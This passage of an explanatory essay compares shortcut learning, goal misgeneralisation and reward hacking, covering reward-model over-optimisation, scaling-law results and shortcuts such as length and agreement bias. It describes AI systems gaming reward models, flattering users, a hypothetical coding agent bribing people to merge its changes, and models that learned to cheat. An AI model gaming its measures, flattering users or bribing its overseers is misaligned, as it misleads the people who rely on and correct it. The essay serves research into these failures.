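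Hägele and colleagues believe that their own tasks had no serious misspecification. Where an objective is badly specified, they worry that bias_spec will dominate, because variance and bias_mesa should shrink towards zero as models become more capable. Their reasoning is plausible for inputs like those in training, but less convincing for a cow on a beach, because the cow rule and the grass rule fit farm photographs equally well, however capable the detector is.

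Two cases are easy to classify under this scheme. The program that selected patients by predicted health costs had the wrong label, while the grass detector had correct labels that fitted two rules. Tests for computer code are harder to classify. They may agree with good judgement on nearly every program that people would normally write, but a search for programs that pass can find one that doesn't solve the task. This is still a gap between the ideal and design objectives, but checking the tests on ordinary programs might never reveal it.

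### Feedback that nobody gave

One of Shah and colleagues' examples is hard to classify. OpenAI fine-tuned the language model InstructGPT on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, but it gave detailed advice when someone asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught. Shah and colleagues speculate that the fine-tuning data included few harmful requests, so the rule "give an informative answer" fitted the data as well as the intended rule did. If so, the model's response was an example of goal misgeneralisation.

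However, OpenAI had told the labellers who compared answers to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness. They might have preferred the advice on stealing, in which case the feedback was at fault. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that the labellers probably disagreed about such answers, and Shah and colleagues leave the case open.

The design objective has no obvious value on inputs that did not appear in training, so someone has to decide what the feedback would have been. This is easy for a game like CoinRun, because the reward is a program that anyone can run on a new level. Human feedback is harder to determine, because it depends on who gives it, what instructions they have and whether the output misleads them.

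Shah and colleagues also imagine a coding system that learns from programmers' comparisons of its proposed changes. It ends up pursuing clicks on the "merge" button, which accepts a change, and eventually bribes people to click. The same training history can be described as misgeneralisation or reward hacking, depending on the design objective. The system has misgeneralised if the objective was "changes that programmers judge to be useful", but it is hacking its reward if the objective was "changes that get merged", because bribery satisfies that objective perfectly.

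A good objection to sorting failures this way is that feedback nobody gave can't have affected the model. If engineers changed their minds about how they would label beach photographs but never added any to the training set, the detector would stay the same. It is more useful to ask whether the feedback people actually gave was wrong. For InstructGPT, the answer depends on which harmful requests were in the data and which answers the labellers chose.

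Whether the feedback was good isn't always clear either, because a model can give the right output for the wrong reason. The grass detector correctly answered "cow" on the farm, and its training rewarded that answer. That feedback was good if it was meant only to check outputs, but inadequate if it was also meant to check how the model reached them. Training data can also contain a few wrong labels among many ambiguous ones, and both may contribute to a single failure.

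### Are inner failures really outer ones?

The essay *“Inner Alignment Failures” Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures* argues that failures to generalise from training to deployment always belong on the outer side. It counts a training objective as aligned only if every system that does well in training also does well in deployment. Now suppose that a trained system behaves badly in deployment. There are two possibilities:

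1. The system has the best possible training score. Then the best score is compatible with bad behaviour, so the objective and training environment were at fault.
2. The system does not have the best possible score. Then training failed to optimise fully.

On this view, an inner failure can arise only from imperfect optimisation. The grass detector scores perfectly on farm photographs, so it counts as an outer failure.

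The essay illustrates the difference between outer and inner failures with evolution, which "trained" people to reproduce. It counts the desire for birth control as an outer failure. Birth control didn't exist in our ancestors' environment, so the desire didn't reduce their reproduction, and even perfect optimisation there would not have removed it. Masturbation counts as an inner failure because it was always possible and presumably wasted some effort, so more thorough optimisation would probably have removed it.

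One critic replied that deployment always differs from training in some way, so this definition would make almost every problem an outer alignment problem. Researchers had introduced the term "inner alignment" to describe a worrying kind of generalisation failure. The essay's author answered that training and deployment needn't be identical, as long as the training procedure is robust to the differences that matter.

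Another participant preferred to define outer alignment by the reward function alone, based on whether it would favour good behaviour given unlimited data. A third objected that "unlimited data" has to include every situation that could arise, which makes the property very hard to check. This person preferred to ask only whether the reward favours good behaviour on the training distribution.

The author later decided that much of the disagreement came from different definitions, and restated the argument in the critics' terms:

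outer alignment + no generalisation error + full optimisation ⇒ alignment

The grass detector clearly has a generalisation error. The remaining dispute is whether the choice of photographs is part of the objective, as Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua hold, or separate from it. In either case, the engineers should add photographs of beaches and empty meadows.

### A reward model is a supervised model

Developers can rarely write a formula for a good answer, so they often train a reward model to predict which of two answers people prefer. Each training example has a prompt x, a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻. The reward model r gives each answer a score, and a common loss is

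ℓ = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)),

where σ is the logistic function. The loss is small when the preferred answer scores much higher than the rejected one. Developers then train another model, the policy, to produce answers that get high scores.

A reward model can learn a shortcut just as a cow detector can. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) give the example of training data in which longer answers are always better. The reward model may infer that length is always good, although beyond some point extra length no longer improves an answer. Gao and colleagues had seen optimised models write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

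Training a policy against a reward model makes high-scoring answers more common, including unusual ones that the reward model overrates. Optimisation therefore works as a search for the reward model's errors, even if nobody intends it to. A cow detector, by contrast, receives a picture of a beach only if someone happens to take one.

The result involves both a generalisation error and reward hacking. The reward model had accurate labels but generalised badly from them, as the grass detector did. This error gave the policy a misspecified objective, and the policy learned what that objective rewarded, which is reward hacking.

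Both models can be parts of one system. Ngo and colleagues describe an agent that plans using one learned part that predicts the result of each action and another that predicts the reward of each result. If the reward predictions are systematically biased, predicting results more accurately makes the agent better at planning towards the wrong outcome. They call this goal misgeneralisation because the bias is inside the agent, although the mechanism is the same as when a policy exploits a separate reward model.

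Concern about optimising a badly specified objective is much older than these methods. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, trace it to an article Norbert Wiener published in 1960.

### One bad score in a thousand

A small example shows how little error reward hacking requires. Suppose a policy can give any of 1,000 answers to a question, each equally likely at first. One answer is worthless, with a true value of 0, and the true values of the other 999 are spread evenly from just above 0 to 1. The reward model scores those 999 exactly right but gives the worthless answer a score of 2.

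This reward model is excellent by ordinary standards. Its mean error is 2/1,000 = 0.002, and it picks the better answer in 99.8% of all possible pairs. A test on 100 random answers would miss the faulty score about 90% of the time. But a policy that always picks the highest-scoring answer will give the worthless one and lose the full value of 1.

Marklund and colleagues describe a measure of such losses called normalised regret:

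(best value − value achieved) / (best value − worst value)

For this policy it is (1 − 0)/(1 − 0) = 1, the worst possible result.

Weaker optimisation does less damage. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers at random from the policy and keeps the one with the highest score. The table gives approximate averages for the example.

| Answers drawn | Reward model's score | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
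| 10 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 31 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| 100 | 1.09 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 1.63 | 0.37 |
| Always the top-scoring answer | 2.00 | 0 |

At first, drawing more answers mostly yields better ones. After about 31 draws, more draws add little, and the growing chance of drawing the worthless answer outweighs that gain. The reward model's score rises throughout, so a developer who watched only that score would have no reason to stop.

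A low mean error limits how much value the policy can lose, but only weakly. Let y* be the best answer and ŷ the one the reward model scores highest. The policy can lose value only if the reward model underrates y*, overrates ŷ, or both. The loss therefore can't exceed the sum of all the errors, which for N equally likely answers is N times the mean error. To guarantee a loss of at most 0.1 with 1,000 answers, the mean error would have to be at most 0.0001. A 100-word text with only two choices for each word has more than 10³⁰ versions, so no realistic test of average error could give a useful guarantee for a policy that is free to choose any of them.

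One well-chosen label would fix the error in this example. A person who judged the answer that the optimised policy gives would see the error immediately, whereas someone labelling randomly chosen answers would have to label about 1,000 on average to find it. But this works only if people can recognise a worthless answer, and fallible supervisors sometimes can't.

### When a proxy is safe to optimise

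*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* gives a formal definition of the danger. Let J₁(π) be the true reward that a policy π earns on average, and J₂(π) its average reward under the proxy. The pair of rewards is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

In other words, the proxy scores π higher although π′ is really better. The paper's example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because it never scores a worse choice of rooms above a better one. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms.

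The proxy for two rooms is safe only because the robot must choose a definite set of rooms. The paper proves that if policies can also act at random, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. A reward model can rank every single answer correctly and still score a worse policy higher. Suppose three answers have true values of 0, 0.5 and 1, and a reward model scores them 0, 0.9 and 1. One policy always gives the middle answer. Another gives the best answer 60% of the time and the worst 40% of the time. The second policy has the higher average true value, 0.6 to 0.5, but the reward model gives the first a higher average score, 0.9 to 0.6.

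The paper concludes that learned rewards are "almost certainly hackable" and so can't be optimised safely. It recommends using them to train a policy in a controlled setting, then validating the policy before deployment. It concedes that the definition may be too strict. A policy trained to the highest possible score on the three-answer reward model would give the best answer, so a hackable reward won't necessarily be hacked. The paper also describes an earlier experiment in which optimising a deliberately imperfect reward led to hacking in five of nine settings.

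*Correlated Proxies* (2024) also criticises this definition as too restrictive, and argues that a definition needs a threshold for how low the true reward must fall. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) states the alternative that came out of this work. The proxy must correlate with the true reward on the behaviour of a reference policy π_ref, such as the model before optimisation. It is hackable if the policy that maximises it, π*, does worse than the reference policy in truth:

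J₁(π*) < J₁(π_ref)

The reward model with one bad score in a thousand is hackable by this definition. Its scores have a correlation of about 0.98 with the true values, but maximising them lowers the true value from 0.5 to 0. The three-answer reward model isn't hackable. This definition agrees better with the ordinary meaning of "reward hacking", although a policy could still miss most of the possible gain without falling below the reference.

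### Measuring over-optimisation

Gao and colleagues measured the effect of optimising against real reward models. Because human judgements are expensive, they replaced the human judges with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores, the "gold" reward, as the truth. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its choices between pairs of answers. They then optimised policies against each proxy, using either best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning.

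The gold reward rose at first and then fell, as in the table above. To describe the curves, Gao and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the optimised policy π has moved from the original π₀:

KL = Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y))

A policy that always gives one answer out of 1,000 that were equally likely has a divergence of log 1,000, or about 6.9. With d = √KL, the gold reward was close to

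R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling, and
R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β are constants fitted to each reward model. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and is back where it started at d = α/β. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from data on up to 1,000 answers, and it held when they extended the test to 60,000.

Larger reward models had a smaller β for best-of-n sampling, so their gold reward peaked higher and after more optimisation. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were hardly better than chance. Larger policies gained less from optimisation than smaller ones, and did not over-optimise more. Penalising the policy for moving away from the original worked only as well as stopping training early.

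The proxies' labels always agreed with the gold reward, so wrong labels can't explain the decline. Nor can simple random noise. If a proxy's score is the true value X plus independent noise Z, both normally distributed, each extra point of score still brings

Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

points of true value on average. The gold reward would rise more slowly than the proxy's score, but it would not fall. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to answers outside the reward model's training distribution, where its scores no longer follow the gold reward. Their experiment leaves out the further problem of human labels that don't match what people really want.

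Developers can also collect new comparisons on the policy's latest answers and retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues calculate that dividing the training into k rounds adds βd log k to the final gold reward if the same constants apply in every round. They did not test this, and they expect the formula to fail when k is very large.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same kind of curve in methods that train a policy directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these results well, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold reward. Models with less capacity relied more on simple features such as length, and correcting for length did not remove the over-optimisation.

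Aouad and colleagues studied how the best achievable gain depends on the amount of data. In their theoretical model, it can't exceed

σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the spread of true rewards among answers, K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all answers that suit a given prompt. The policy should therefore move further from the original only in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of data. Progress under this law is slow. Ignoring the constants, doubling the gain available from 1,000 comparisons would take about 1,000⁴, or a trillion.

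The test of the law used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gain and log M explained 99.0%, so the exact form is uncertain. Growth in direct proportion to M explained only 57.1%. Finding these peaks required using the gold reward to choose the best stopping point, which a developer with only the proxy couldn't do.

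### Shortcuts in today's reward models

According to *DynaCF* (2026), reward models often favour length, formatting, signs of confidence and stock phrases over real quality, and training a policy on their scores can amplify this bias.

Some of the same cues appear in the data that researchers use to test reward models. *UNMASK* (2026) describes an automatic search for shortcuts in RewardBench2, a benchmark of human preferences. In one part of the benchmark, length and formatting were the main signs of a rejected answer. In the safety part, apologetic refusals predicted the label perfectly where they occurred. In another part, none of the 95 candidate shortcuts was significant. The search didn't test whether any reward model uses these cues, but one that did could score higher on the benchmark without judging quality any better.

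Length is a difficult case because longer answers often contain more information. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) presents a reward model whose average score on mathematical problems hardly changes with answer length (a standard deviation of 0.03 across groups of answers). This is an improvement only if the longer answers were no better than the shorter ones. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) points out that part of the link between reward and length reflects real information and should stay.

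Agreement with the user is even harder to classify. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, explains that a reward model can learn from its training data to associate agreement with quality, and that the policy then exploits this association. If people chose the agreeable answers because they preferred flattery to the truth, the labels were wrong. If they chose them because the users in the data were mostly right, the labels were correct but ambiguous, as they were in Africa and Mani's sums without mistakes.

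*One Bias After Another* (2026) tests for this bias only on questions where the reward model scored the right answer highest when the user made no suggestion. If the model then favours a user's wrong suggestion, the reason can't simply be that it is unable to recognise the right answer, so the test comes close to meeting Shah and colleagues' requirement that a model be capable of the intended task. The researchers tried to remove the bias by changing the model's internal activity, but they couldn't reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing other harm.

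Fixing one shortcut may also leave a policy able to exploit another. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes work by Beigi and colleagues in which answers that exploited length and answers that exploited agreement produced nearly the same internal activity in a reward model. A detector trained on one exploit also worked on the other, and a policy optimised to exploit only one exploited both more.

### Comparing the three faults

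One practical way to tell reward hacking from misgeneralisation is to score the bad output with the training measure. If the score is high, the measure is at fault, and if it is low, the model has learned something other than what the measure favours. A long, empty answer that gets a high score from the reward model is a reward hack. The grass detector's "no cow" for a cow on sand is a failure of generalisation, because it has a high loss once someone supplies the correct label. For InstructGPT, researchers could show labellers the advice on stealing with the original instructions, although they would learn only what those labellers prefer now.

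| | Shortcut learning | Goal misgeneralisation | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is at fault | The model relies on a feature that predicts the label only in training | The feedback was correct but fitted several goals, and the model competently pursues an unintended one | The measure gives high scores to outputs that people don't want |
| Do training scores reveal it? | Not unless the data contain exceptions and someone scores them separately | Usually not, because both goals score well in training | No, the score can keep rising while true performance falls |
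| What would fix it | Examples that separate the features, or training that discourages use of the shortcut | Training situations in which the goals conflict, with correct feedback | A better measure, new judgements of the policy's own outputs, or less optimisation |

The columns overlap. A single classifier can show both a shortcut and goal misgeneralisation, because the first concerns which feature a model uses and the second concerns what its behaviour achieves. A shortcut in a reward model can cause a policy to hack the reward. Reward hacking can in turn lead to a failure of generalisation. For example, models that had learned to cheat from School of Reward Hacks also misbehaved on other tasks.

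The remedy depends on which model has the fault. If the reward model overrates long answers, training the policy more won't help and may make its answers longer. Training several reward models and trusting only the scores they agree on can help with errors that vary with the random seed, but not with a preference for length that all of them learned from the same data. People can correct that preference by comparing long, poor answers with short, good ones.

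Where no such examples exist, it may be possible to discourage the shortcut directly. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) describes reliance shaping, a method that penalises a model during training for relying on a chosen concept. On a standard set of bird pictures, it corrected reliance on the background even when the background predicted every training label. The model could still detect the background but no longer based its answer on it. However, someone first has to identify the concept, and the penalty doesn't always work as intended. During training, the concept sometimes disappeared from the model, moved to a different internal direction, or took a nonlinear form that the penalty didn't reach.
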